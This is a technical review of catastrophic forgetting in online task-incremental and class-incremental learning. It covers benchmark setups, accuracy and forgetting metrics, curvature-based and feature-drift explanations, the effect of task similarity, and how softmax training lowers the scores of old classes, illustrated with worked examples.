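# Catastrophic forgetting in online task-incremental and class-incremental learning: regularisers, replay buffers and pretrained features

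## The online setting, its two test conditions and how forgetting is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of earlier learning when an artificial neural network trains on something new. A network that can tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and then trains only on 2s and 3s, usually ends up good at 2s and 3s and useless at 0s and 1s. Keeping all the old data and retraining on everything would avoid this, but it takes storage and computation, and privacy rules sometimes forbid it. Researchers in continual learning (the field that trains one model on data whose content changes over time) therefore look for ways to keep old abilities with little or no old data. The online version of the problem is stricter because images arrive in small batches and each batch is available only once.

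### Gradient steps, backbone and head

An image classifier is a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training begins with a batch of labelled images. The network computes scores for each image, and a loss function condenses the scores and the correct labels into one number that is large when the scores are wrong. Calculus then gives the gradient, which holds, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. The training program moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

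$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which scales each update, called a gradient step. One run through the whole dataset is a pass, or epoch, and ordinary training makes many passes, with the examples in shuffled order.

The layers of the network fall into two parts. The backbone turns an image into a list of numbers, its features. The head, usually a single final layer, turns the features into one score per class, and these scores are the logits. To get probabilities from logits z, the network applies the softmax formula

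$$p(o \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_o}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

and the usual loss is −log p for the correct class. The sum in the denominator runs over the classes among which the network may choose. A good deal of what follows depends on which classes those are.

Each update uses only the images in the current batch. All classes share the backbone's weights, so a step that lowers the loss on new images can raise it on old ones, and no term in the loss measures this increase.

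### The first reports

Psychologists noticed the problem first, because they were using small networks as models of human memory. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on the 17 "ones" addition facts (1+1 through 9+1, and 1+2 through 1+9) until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 "twos" facts. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the twos, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. McCloskey and Cohen compared this with a 1959 experiment in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and forgot the first list only gradually.

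Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks that studied items one after another. He also found that more learning did not reliably make a network better at telling studied items from new ones, and sometimes made it worse. He tried several repairs, including a model with prelearned memory, and none of them worked. Prior training did help in early work by McRae and Hetherington, which French also reviews. They pre-trained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain, and catastrophic interference vanished from its later learning, presumably because new examples then resembled what the network already represented. Both studies used tiny networks on toy problems, so neither settles much about modern image models, but researchers have disagreed about whether prior training protects a network since the field's early years.

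Early researchers also disagreed over what counts as forgetting. Ratcliff, McCloskey and Cohen used an "exact recognition" test, which counted an answer as correct only if every output unit came within 0.5 of its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long the network took to relearn the old material. It often relearned very quickly, so some of the knowledge remained, though later work found cases where it was completely lost. The linear probe is the modern version of the relearning test. Researchers freeze the backbone and train a new linear classifier on its features, using all the data seen so far, to measure how much information the features still hold.

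### The stream and the single pass

In online learning the data arrive as a stream of small batches, commonly ten images each, and the model updates after every batch. The stream is a sequence of tasks, each with its own set of classes. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) set out an influential early form of this protocol. It was a reaction to the usual practice at the time, which was to train on a few large tasks, make several passes over each, and report only average performance. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used 20 small tasks and showed the learner each example once.

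The learner sees each incoming batch once, but it may take several gradient steps on that batch before moving on. Afterwards, it can use the batch's images again only if it kept them in a replay buffer, a small fixed-size store of past examples. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* (Soutif-Cormerais, Cossu and colleagues, 2023) uses three steps per batch on one benchmark and nine on another, mixing in different stored images at each step. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) also allows a few steps per batch. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for such experiments, implements the strict single-pass version as one epoch with a batch size of 10. Its documentation describes a side effect, intra-task forgetting, in which later batches of a task erode what the model learned from earlier batches of the same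 task.

The model must also be usable at any time. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues therefore do not consider a method online if it needs a long retraining session before it can make predictions.

### Task-incremental and class-incremental testing

MNIST is a dataset of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. Split MNIST divides the ten digits into five tasks: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. Suppose a network has trained on all five tasks in order and is then tested on an image of a 0. In task-incremental learning, the network is also given a label identifying the image's task, so it only has to choose between 0 and 1. In class-incremental learning, it gets no task label and must choose among all ten digits. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second.

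A third setting, domain-incremental learning, is easy to confuse with these. Here the task label is also missing, but every task has the same possible answers, so the network doesn't need to identify the task. On Split MNIST, it classifies each digit as even or odd.

van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, ran Split MNIST in all three ways, with two reference points. Sequential training means training on each task in turn with no protection against forgetting, and joint training means training on the data of all tasks together. Their runs were not online: each task got 2,000 batches of 128 images, about 21 passes over its data.

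| Setting | Task label at test time | Question for an image of a 0 | Sequential training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | supplied | Is it a 0 or a 1? | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | withheld | Is it even or odd? | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | withheld | Which of the ten digits is it? | 19.9% | 98.2% |

The digits were paired at random in each run, so the pairs the network had to tell apart varied. The 19.9% is the score of a network that classifies the two most recent digits correctly and assigns every other image to one of them. The 84.3% comes from the same kind of training on the same data. Part of the gap arises because the task label rules out eight of the nine wrong answers before the network chooses.

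How much the label helps depends on the size of the tasks. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), who call the two conditions multi-head and single-head evaluation, point out that with one class per task the label would be the answer. The label also makes it possible to avoid forgetting entirely, by training a separate small network for each task and using the label to pick the right one. Van de Ven and colleagues therefore argue that the proper challenge in task-incremental learning is sharing knowledge between tasks without using excessive resources.

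The test condition does not determine what the learner knows during training. In both task-incremental and class-incremental learning, the learner normally has the task identity of its training images, as *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) states. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues distinguish task labels, which attach to individual images, from task boundaries, the moments when the stream switches from one task to the next. A learner may know the boundaries without having the labels. According to *Bio-inspired, task-free continual learning through activity regularization*, most methods need the boundaries because they update the loss or the network structure at each switch. "Task-free" or "boundary-agnostic" learning withholds the boundaries as well. Two class-incremental results can therefore come from methods that had quite different amounts of information about the tasks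 during training.

### The benchmarks

Most experiments use one or more of three colour-image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, which Split CIFAR-10 usually divides into five tasks of two classes. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, 500 for each of its 100 classes, and 10,000 test images. Researchers divide it into ten tasks of ten classes or 20 tasks of five. TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, has 100,000 training images of 64×64 pixels in 200 classes, which Split TinyImageNet often divides into 20 tasks of ten classes.

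A single pass allows little training. In the 20-task Split CIFAR-100 of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, each task has 2,500 images, which makes 250 batches of ten. In the offline ten-task version of van de Ven and colleagues, each task gets 5,000 batches of 256, or 256 passes over its 5,000 images. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, although both are called Split CIFAR-100.

Joint training with many passes is therefore an unfair comparison for an online method. A fairer one is the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) reference, which makes a single pass over the same data in shuffled order, so that every batch is a random draw from the whole dataset. The gap between joint training and the i.i.d. reference is the accuracy lost by seeing the data only once, and the gap between the i.i.d. reference and the online method is the accuracy lost by seeing the data in order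 instead of shuffled. In the 2023 evaluation, the i.i.d. reference reached only 35.3% on Split CIFAR-100, in a class-incremental test with three steps per batch and a replay buffer.

### Accuracy, forgetting and backward transfer

After each task the experimenter tests the network on held-out images from every task so far. Write $a_{k,j}$ for the accuracy on task j after training up to task k. Take an invented run over three tasks, in per cent:

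| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90 | | |
| Task 2 | 50 | 88 | |
| Task 3 | 40 | 45 | 86 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the latest row:

$$A_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_{k,j}$$

For the last row this gives (40 + 45 + 86) / 3 = 57.0. Forgetting, in the definition of Chaudhry and colleagues, compares each earlier task's present accuracy with its best past accuracy and averages the drops:

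$$F_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\Big(\max_{l<k} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j}\Big)$$

Accuracy has fallen from 90 to 40 on task 1 and from 88 to 45 on task 2, so forgetting is (50 + 43) / 2 = 46.5 points. Task 3 is left out because no task has come after it.

Backward transfer, from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, uses the accuracy measured just after a task ended in place of the best past value, and reverses the sign:

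$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(a_{T,i} - a_{i,i}\big)$$

where T is the number of tasks. For the run above it is −46.5. The two measures part company when a later task helps an earlier one for a while. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, accuracy on the first task goes 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 over four tasks. Forgetting is then 0.3 and backward transfer −0.2.

Small differences between published formulas can change the score substantially. The average forgetting formula in the 2023 online evaluation divides by k and includes the current task, whose drop is zero by construction. On the record above, that formula gives 31.0 instead of 46.5 for the same network. Comparing forgetting scores across papers is unsafe without checking the denominator.

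Every result has to be reported with the number of passes over each task, because it affects both measures. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained one network sequentially on 20 tasks of rotated MNIST digits, with 1,000 images per task. It ended at 53% average accuracy and −0.08 backward transfer with one pass per task, and at 43% and −0.40 with five. When the data were shuffled, the extra passes instead raised the network's accuracy from 83% to 89%. Forgetting was five times worse with five passes, partly because the network had learned more to begin with. Their figures imply that its accuracy on a task just after training on it was about 61% with one pass and about 81% with five.

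### A learner that forgets nothing

Forgetting alone is a poor measure of a learner's quality. An untrained network whose weights never change, tested task-incrementally with ten classes per task, scores about 10% on every task throughout. Its forgetting is zero, yet it is far less useful than the learner in the table above, whose forgetting is 46.5.

Chaudhry and colleagues proposed a companion measure for this failure, called intransigence. It is the accuracy of a jointly trained reference on task k minus $a_{k,k}$, the learner's own accuracy on that task just after training on it. If the reference reached 90% on the third task, intransigence would be 4 points for the learner in the table and 80 for the frozen one. Using both measures matters most for regularisers, the methods that penalise changes to weights or outputs important for earlier tasks, because a strong enough penalty always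 reduces forgetting to a low level by stopping the network from learning.

### Why class-incremental accuracy falls without forgetting

In class-incremental testing, the standard formula can report forgetting even for a learner that knows nothing and guesses at random among the classes seen so far. With ten classes per task, its accuracy on task 1 is 10% after the first task, 5% after the second and 3.3% after the third. Its average forgetting is then 4.2 points, entirely because there are more classes to choose from.

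Even well-trained networks lose accuracy when they have to choose among more classes. A network can label badly written 1s correctly when the only alternative is 0. Once 7 is added, it will label some of those 1s as 7, even if it separates 0 from 1 as well as before. Joint training isolates this effect from forgetting, because the network learns all the classes together. On Split CIFAR-100, with 256 passes over the data and convolutional layers pretrained on CIFAR-10, the joint networks of van de Ven and colleagues scored 78.8% when choosing among the ten classes of a known task and 49.8% when choosing among all 100.

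*Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) raised a version of this complaint, that the forgetting measure counts ordinary confusion between similar classes as forgetting. Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, built a replacement. Their cumulative accuracy $b_k^t$ is the accuracy after task t on test images from the first k tasks, with the network allowed to choose only among the classes of those k tasks. Because k stays fixed while t grows, the question stays equally hard. Cumulative forgetting is the drop from the best value:

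$$f_k^t = \max_{i \le t} b_k^i - b_k^t$$

averaged over the earlier values of k.

Standard and cumulative forgetting differed greatly when measured on the same networks. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with multi-epoch training from random weights and 20 stored images per class, standard forgetting was 28.8 points and cumulative forgetting was 0.4. With two stored images per class, they were 81.6 and 4.0. The paper concluded that forgetting is not the main cause of low class-incremental accuracy.

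Cumulative accuracy excludes the logits of every class learned after task k. If a network labels an image of an old class as a newer one, the error isn't counted as long as the correct class still has the highest logit among the old classes. A forgetting score near zero therefore means that the network can still tell its early classes from one another. It doesn't show whether the network can also distinguish them from classes learned since, which is the ability class-incremental users need.

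Online studies use both standard and cumulative forgetting. The 2023 evaluation defines both, and adds average anytime accuracy, which is the mean of the average accuracy over every step of the stream, and a worst-case accuracy for sudden dips. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) still reports final average accuracy and forgetting, with every evaluation over all the classes learned so far. Forgetting measured this way partly reflects the added difficulty of distinguishing more classes, and this effect grows with the length of the stream.

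## Why learning a new task damages an old one

How much a gradient step on new images harms an old task depends on the slope and curvature of the old task's loss at the current weights. A short calculation separates their effects.

### One step on the new task

Write $L_o$ for the loss on the old task and $L_n$ for the loss on the new one, with gradients $g_o$ and $g_n$ at the current weights θ. One step on the new task changes the weights by $-\eta g_n$. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point from its slope and curvature there, gives the change in the old loss:

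$$L_o(\theta - \eta g_n) - L_o(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_o^\top g_n + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_n^\top H_o\, g_n$$

The matrix $H_o$ is the Hessian of the old loss. It holds the second derivatives, and with them the curvature in every direction.

The first term, which contains the product of the two gradients, is negative when they point in broadly the same direction, so learning the new task also lowers the old loss, and positive when they conflict. The second term measures the curvature of the old loss along the step and is zero if the old loss is flat in that direction.

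With a small learning rate, the first term is normally much larger than the second, because η² is far smaller than η. But $g_o$ shrinks as the network learns the old task and reaches zero at a minimum of the old loss. Only the second term remains there, and it can't be negative. The first step away from a well-learned task therefore either leaves the old loss unchanged or raises it. *PLATE* (2026) concludes that updates should avoid the directions in which the old loss curves most. Those directions are hard to estimate reliably without the old data.

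The same reasoning covers longer stretches of training, as long as the weights stay near the old minimum. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) points out that the old loss depends only on where the weights end up, and not on the algorithm that moved them. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, apply the expansion to the whole displacement Δw between the end of the first task and the end of the second:

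$$F \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta w^\top H_o\, \Delta w \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \lambda_{\max} \lVert \Delta w \rVert^2$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in any direction. By this account a network forgets less if it settles in a wide, flat minimum and then doesn't move far. Dropout (switching off random units during training), small batches and a high learning rate that falls from task to task all push it that way. On Permuted MNIST, whose tasks scramble the pixels of the digits in different fixed patterns, forgetting of the first task was 1.6 when both tasks used such settings and 19.4 when neither did. It was 4.8 when only the first task used them and 12.5 when only the second did. So the way the network learned the old task mattered more, as the curvature account predicts, although these settings change other things besides curvature.

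*Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) objects that forgetting varies a great deal with the choice of second task, even when the first minimum is the same. The exact expression allows for this variation because Δw depends on the second task. The bound does not, because it assumes that the weights move in the worst possible direction, which Mirzadeh and colleagues concede is unlikely in a network with very many weights.

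### Forgetting with room to spare

Take a model with only two weights and these losses:

$$L_o = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - 1)^2, \qquad L_n = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 + 1)^2$$

After learning the old task, the model has weights $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 0)$, where the old loss is zero. Both components of the new task's gradient equal $w_1 + w_2 + 1$, so each step changes the two weights by the same amount. With a learning rate of 0.1, training goes as follows.

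| Step | Weights | Gradient-product term | Curvature term | Old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | | | 0 |
| 1 | (0.8, −0.2) | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | (0.64, −0.36) | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.065 |
| End | (0, −1) | | | 0.5 |

On the first step, all the damage comes from curvature. After that step the gradient of the old loss is no longer zero, and the gradient product causes most of the damage from then on. *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023) shows a similar pattern over a long sequence of tasks, where each new task adds its own curvature term plus a cross term between its displacement and the sum of the earlier ones. The cross term can be negative, in which case the later task undoes part of the damage.

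Training ends at (0, −1), where the new loss is zero and the old loss is one half. The point (1, −2) solves both tasks exactly, but gradient descent on the new loss stops at the solution nearest the start, and (0, −1) is about 1.4 away while (1, −2) is 2 away. The gradient of the new loss doesn't distinguish $w_1$, which affects the old loss, from $w_2$, which doesn't. Gradient descent on the sum of the two losses would have reached (1, −2).

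Forgetting therefore does not prove that a model is too small, and experiments with real networks support this, at least on small benchmarks. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained three types of network on CIFAR-10, split into two tasks of five classes, with a separate head for each task and 30 passes over each. They varied the width of the networks, which changed the number of weights by up to roughly a factor of ten. Wider networks scored better on each task, but the percentage drop on the first task hardly changed.

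Training on the old task again reduces the forgetting. It moves the model from (0, −1) to (1, −1), and training on the new task then takes it to (0.5, −1.5), where the old loss is 0.125 instead of 0.5. Each further round halves the remaining error in $w_1$, and the model approaches (1, −2). According to *Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026), Evron and colleagues (2022) analysed linear models with more weights than they need by treating training as alternating projections onto each task's set of solutions. In a single-pass stream, however, the model normally doesn't return to the old task.

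### Damage to the features and damage to the head

In a real classifier, learning a new task can damage an old one in two ways. The backbone may stop producing the features that separate the old classes, or it may still produce them in a form that the head no longer classifies correctly. With one head per task, the old head's weights barely change while the network learns a new task, so any errors of the second kind come from changes in the backbone. A shared head changes too, and in class-incremental training the steps on new classes also lower the logits of old ones.

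Ramasesh and colleagues compared how each layer of their CIFAR-10 networks responded to the same images before and after the second task. The layers near the input stayed much the same, while those near the output changed a lot. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task barely reduced accuracy on it. When they reset the highest layers of the backbone to their values from the end of the first task, leaving the head alone, accuracy on the first task rose sharply. Resetting the same number of low layers raised it far less. *Generative Feature Replay For Class-Incremental Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports the same gradual loss of similarity with depth on CIFAR-100 split into four tasks.

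Features can change and still be useful for an old task, so researchers test them with linear probes. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) compares the accuracy of the network's own head with that of a probe trained on its frozen features, using replay buffers of various sizes. The probe's accuracy on old tasks fell much less than the head's. The gap was wide when all tasks shared one head and much smaller when each task had its own.

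*Lost or Hidden?*, by Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), found that most of the change in a network's features after learning a new task was a reversible shift, with some real loss. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 in two tasks of five classes with task-incremental testing, using the settings of the Mammoth software library. Under sequential training, accuracy on the first task fell from 93.3% to 66.9%. They then fitted a linear map from the new features of the first task's images back to the old features, and applied a probe from the end of the first task to the mapped features. The map restored most of the lost probe accuracy. Recovery was complete only for Learning without Forgetting, a regulariser that holds the network's outputs steady, but there the network's own accuracy had fallen only from 91.4% to 90.8%. On a ten-task version of TinyImageNet, recovery after sequential training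 weakened somewhat as more tasks followed.

The fitted map needs the old images and a copy of the old network, so it is useful only for diagnosis. A more practical test is to let the network relearn from a few old examples. Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, did this on several task sequences, including CIFAR-100 split into either 10 or 20 tasks. Without any examples, the sequentially trained network was often close to guessing on old tasks. After adapting to five examples per class, it came near the accuracy of networks that had used a replay buffer throughout training. Five examples per class helped much less on tasks the network had never seen, so the recovery wasn't just fast learning from a good general-purpose backbone.

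### Can a feature fade?

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, are less optimistic about what survives. They treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs, written as a vector φ whose length is the feature's strength. (Here "feature" means one recognisable pattern, such as a kind of texture, and not the whole list of numbers that the backbone produces.) A layer usually represents more patterns than it has dimensions, so the vectors overlap. The share of space that belongs to feature i alone is

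$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i^\top \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i^\top \phi_j)^2}$$

Training on a new task can harm an old feature by turning it towards another (overlap) or by shrinking it (fading). For example, if a layer holds two features of length 1 at right angles, each has a share of 1. If the cosine of the angle between them rises to 0.6, each share drops to about 0.74, and if the first feature then shrinks to half its length, its share falls to 0.41. Masip and colleagues argue that later layers can't repair either loss. Training can also leave a feature's share intact but move the feature out of line with the head, which a new head would fix.

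They tested the idea on a toy model with 80 known features in 20 dimensions, trained for 10,000 passes on each of five tasks. Forgetting was mild when each task used its own features. It was worst when all features stayed active in every task but each task needed only a few of them. They then trained a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on Split CIFAR-10 with one head per task. Features important to a task grew stronger while the network learned it and faded afterwards, but the overlap between features changed little. A new head built to match the shifted features recovered the first task's accuracy but only a little of the others'.

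This seems to contradict the recovery that Filus and colleagues found. The difference may be partly due to how each group built its repair. A map fitted to data can amplify a faded feature, while the assembled head weighted each feature by its original importance. The networks also differed, and Masip and colleagues call their transformer results preliminary. They also found that earlier layers gained capacity during training, whereas Ramasesh and colleagues had found them stable.

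When knowledge returns after a few examples, something specific to the old task clearly remained in the weights. But the five examples per class also supplied information about which classes to choose among and what they look like. An online learner has to answer at any moment, and if it kept no old images, it has nothing to relearn from. Its user gets wrong answers whether the old knowledge is lost or only inaccessible. Filus and colleagues accept this point when they write that information a linear head can no longer read may be functionally equivalent to forgetting. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy, because intact features need only a corrected head, which a few stored images may be enough to train, while features that fade need protection during training on the new task.

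Networks also forget some examples of a task sooner than others. *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning* (Hacohen and Tuytelaars, 2024) trained ten networks on CIFAR-100 split into two tasks, with 100 passes over each task and task-incremental testing. During the second task, the networks first forgot the images they had learned late in the first task, and they mostly retained the ones they had learned early. Learning speed here is the fraction of passes after which the network classifies an image correctly, so it has no direct counterpart in single-pass training.

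### Why half-similar tasks do the most harm

Similar tasks use the same features, which could make them interfere less or more. Ramasesh and colleagues found both effects. When a network first learned to tell apart two CIFAR-10 classes, either two animals or two objects, a second pair of the same kind caused less forgetting than a pair of the other kind. But when the first task contained two animals and two objects, a second task with two animals damaged the animal classes more than the object classes.

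Their explanation uses a simplified network whose features freeze after the first task, so that only the head keeps learning. The change in the logits for an old image x is then a sum over the new training images x′, each weighted by the overlap Θ(x, x′) between the features of the two images:

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_{x'} \Theta(x, x')\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}$$

If the new images have nothing in common with the old ones, the overlap Θ is zero and the old logits do not change. If the two tasks are identical, Θ is large, but further training only continues the first task and does no harm. Forgetting requires both overlap and disagreement, so it is greatest when the tasks are moderately similar. A network trained only on animals has had no reason to represent objects differently, so an object task is partly similar to its first task, whereas a network trained on both has learned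 to keep them apart. Ramasesh and colleagues tested this by blending the images and labels of a dissimilar second task with those of the first in varying proportions, and found that forgetting was greatest at intermediate blends.

The two-weight model shows the same peak. Keep the shared solution at (1, −2) and rotate the new task's line of solutions around it. Let φ now be the angle between the directions of the two tasks' gradients, which was 45° in the example. The start lies 2 away from the shared solution, so training moves the weights by 2 sin φ to reach the new line, and a fraction cos φ of that movement is along $w_1$. The old loss ends at

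$$L_o = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 \sin\varphi \cos\varphi)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\sin^2 2\varphi$$

This is zero at 0°, where the old solution already solves the new task, and zero at 90°, where the new task only changes $w_2$. The maximum, one half, is at 45°, so the original example was the worst case.

Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, derived the peak in forgetting for small nonlinear networks trained in a single pass, with each input used once. In their model, a "student" network learns from the labels that a fixed "teacher" network produces for random inputs. Each of the two tasks has its own teacher, and the cosine between the teachers' first-layer weights measures how similar their features are. The student has a separate head for each task and enough units to learn both teachers, but it still forgets, most of all when the cosine is intermediate. Lee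 and colleagues suggest that the student can devote separate units to unrelated teachers but struggles to separate teachers that partly resemble each other.

They also varied how similarly the two teachers combined their features, which they call readout similarity. For example, a network could use the same features with different readouts to tell odd digits from even ones and to tell digits up to 4 from larger ones. In simulations of wide networks, the peak of forgetting was lowest when the features were unrelated and the readouts identical. Long after the switch, forgetting was lowest when both the features and the readouts were identical. An online task may end before the network reaches that late stage, so results for long training may not apply to a short stream.

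### A theory for the single pass

Most theoretical work assumes linear models, often trained on each task until they fit it. Cao and colleagues instead analyse a learner that goes through each task's n examples once, in random order, with a constant step size γ and no replay. They assume that the loss on every example is convex, or in the stronger version strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some μ > 0 in every direction. It must also be smooth, with curvature no greater than some L. All tasks have the same amount of data and the same noise. Forgetting, in the theory, is the increase in squared distance between the weights and an old task's optimum $w_i^*$ since the end of that task:

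$$F_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\Big(\lVert w_T - w_i^*\rVert^2 - \lVert w_i - w_i^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

The main result is an upper bound on the expected value of $F_T$. In the strongly convex case it depends on the quantity $q = 4(1-\gamma\mu)^n$, which shrinks as the amount of data grows. For two tasks and q below 1, the bound reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}[F_2] \le (q+2)\,\lVert w_1^* - w_2^* \rVert^2 + V$$

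where V comes from the noise in the order of the examples and grows in proportion to n. If γμ is 0.01, q drops below 1 at about 138 examples. With more tasks, the bound adds up the gaps between all pairs of optima, and multiplies each gap by a further factor of q for every task that comes after the later member of the pair. More data per task therefore shrinks the part due to task differences and enlarges the part due to noise, which wins in the end. In the merely convex case, more data only loosens the bound.

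Both versions give every gap between tasks a weight that is never negative, so the bound can only rise as tasks become less similar. It can't reproduce the peak. The reason lies in how Cao and colleagues obtain it. The distance from the current weights to an old optimum splits into

$$\lVert w_t - w_i^* \rVert^2 = \lVert w_t - w_t^* \rVert^2 + \lVert w_t^* - w_i^* \rVert^2 + 2\,(w_t - w_t^*)^\top (w_t^* - w_i^*)$$

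The last term may be negative, when the learner stops short of the new optimum on the side nearer the old one. The proof replaces it with its largest possible value, $\lVert w_t - w_t^* \rVert^2 + \lVert w_t^* - w_i^* \rVert^2$, so the bound ignores any cancellation from a negative term. Lin and colleagues (2023) kept such terms by deriving exact expressions for linear models with more weights than examples. Cao and colleagues report that the coefficient on a gap in those expressions can be negative, so forgetting need not grow with the gap.

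Strong convexity also excludes the two-weight example, because each of its losses is flat along a line. A strongly convex loss has a single minimum, so two tasks with different minima can't share a solution. Under this assumption, the theory leaves out the case in which a model has enough capacity to solve both tasks. Distance from the old solution is also a crude measure of harm. Moving from (1, 0) to (1, −2) gives a squared distance of 4, but the old loss stays at zero.

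Cao and colleagues tested the trends on small fully connected networks, outside the theory's assumptions. The networks learned six tasks in a single pass with batches of 128 and no replay. These are the results on Split CIFAR-100 with ten classes per task:

| What varied | Value | Final accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images per task | 1,500 | 44.4% | −18.0 |
| | 2,500 | 42.5% | −24.8 |
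| | 5,000 | 39.5% | −25.3 |
| Share of the last task's classes that are absent from task 1 | 0% | 17.7% | −22.4 |
| | 40% | 16.9% | −23.7 |
| | 100% | 14.3% | −26.5 |
| Distance between two similar tasks in the sequence | 1 | 23.6% | 2.0 |
| | 3 | 23.2% | 1.8 |
| | 5 | 21.7% | −0.5 |

Accuracy differs a lot between the three experiments, so only comparisons within each one are safe. Training on more images per task led to more forgetting and lower final accuracy, including on Permuted MNIST. But 5,000 images per task also require about 39 gradient steps, compared with 12 for 1,500 images, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training. Similarly, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato found that their network forgot more with five passes over the data than with one.

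Forgetting rose steadily as the tasks became less similar, with no sign of a peak. This doesn't refute the earlier findings, because the experiment may not have included tasks different enough to avoid interfering with each other. Even two sets of CIFAR-100 classes with no class in common are photographs of everyday things, and a network may represent them in much the same way.

The theory's task-difference terms favour placing similar tasks far apart when q is below 1, and close together when q is above 1 or the losses are merely convex. The networks did better with similar tasks close together. But nobody can determine q for a neural network, so either result would have been consistent with some version of the bound. Lin and colleagues' exact results for linear models instead favour alternating dissimilar tasks in some special cases.

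## Why classes learned at different times are confused

The damage described so far can occur under either test condition because it comes from changes to weights that all tasks share. Class-incremental learning adds another problem, because the network must rank old classes against new ones, but without a replay buffer it never trains on images of both at the same time.

### How new images lower old scores

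For the softmax loss, the gradient with respect to the logit of class c is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - \mathbb{1}[c = y]$$

where y is the correct class and the last term is 1 if c is that class and 0 otherwise. A gradient step raises the correct class's logit in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own probability. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so each image of a new class lowers the scores of all the old ones. In ordinary training, images of the old classes push those scores back up. In a stream, no such images arrive once the task has ended.

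In a simple example, one old class and two new ones, A and B, have equal logits, so each class has probability 1/3. We treat the logits as numbers that a training step changes directly, and calculate the effect of each image from this starting point.

| Image | Old class | New class A | New class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image of A | −η/3 | +2η/3 | −η/3 |
| One image of B | −η/3 | −η/3 | +2η/3 |
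| Total | −2η/3 | +η/3 | +η/3 |

The imbalance comes entirely from the missing image of the old class. One such image would have added 2η/3 to that class's logit and subtracted η/3 from each of the others, bringing all three totals to zero.

As training on A and B continues, each image lowers the old class's logit by less, because the class's probability shrinks, but no image raises it. With a learning rate of 0.1, about 28 images of each new class cut the old class's probability from a third to a tenth, and about 340 cut it to a hundredth. The logit falls fastest just after a switch, when the network still gives high probability to the classes it learned earlier. If the old logit starts 3 above the other two, the old class's probability is 0.91, and one image of each new class lowers its logit by 1.82η, compared with 0.67η when all three logits are equal.

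In a real network, a training step on one image also changes the scores of other images, in proportion to the feature overlap Θ that Ramasesh and colleagues used. A step on a new image therefore lowers an old image's score for its own class c by $\eta\, p_c\, \Theta$, even if the backbone doesn't change. Many networks set negative activations to zero, so Θ can't be negative and the step can't raise the score.

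A separate head for each task removes this effect. The softmax then runs only over A and B, each with probability 1/2. An image of A moves the two logits by +η/2 and −η/2, and an image of B reverses the change. The old logit doesn't appear in the loss, so its gradient is zero, and the only remaining damage comes from changes to the backbone.

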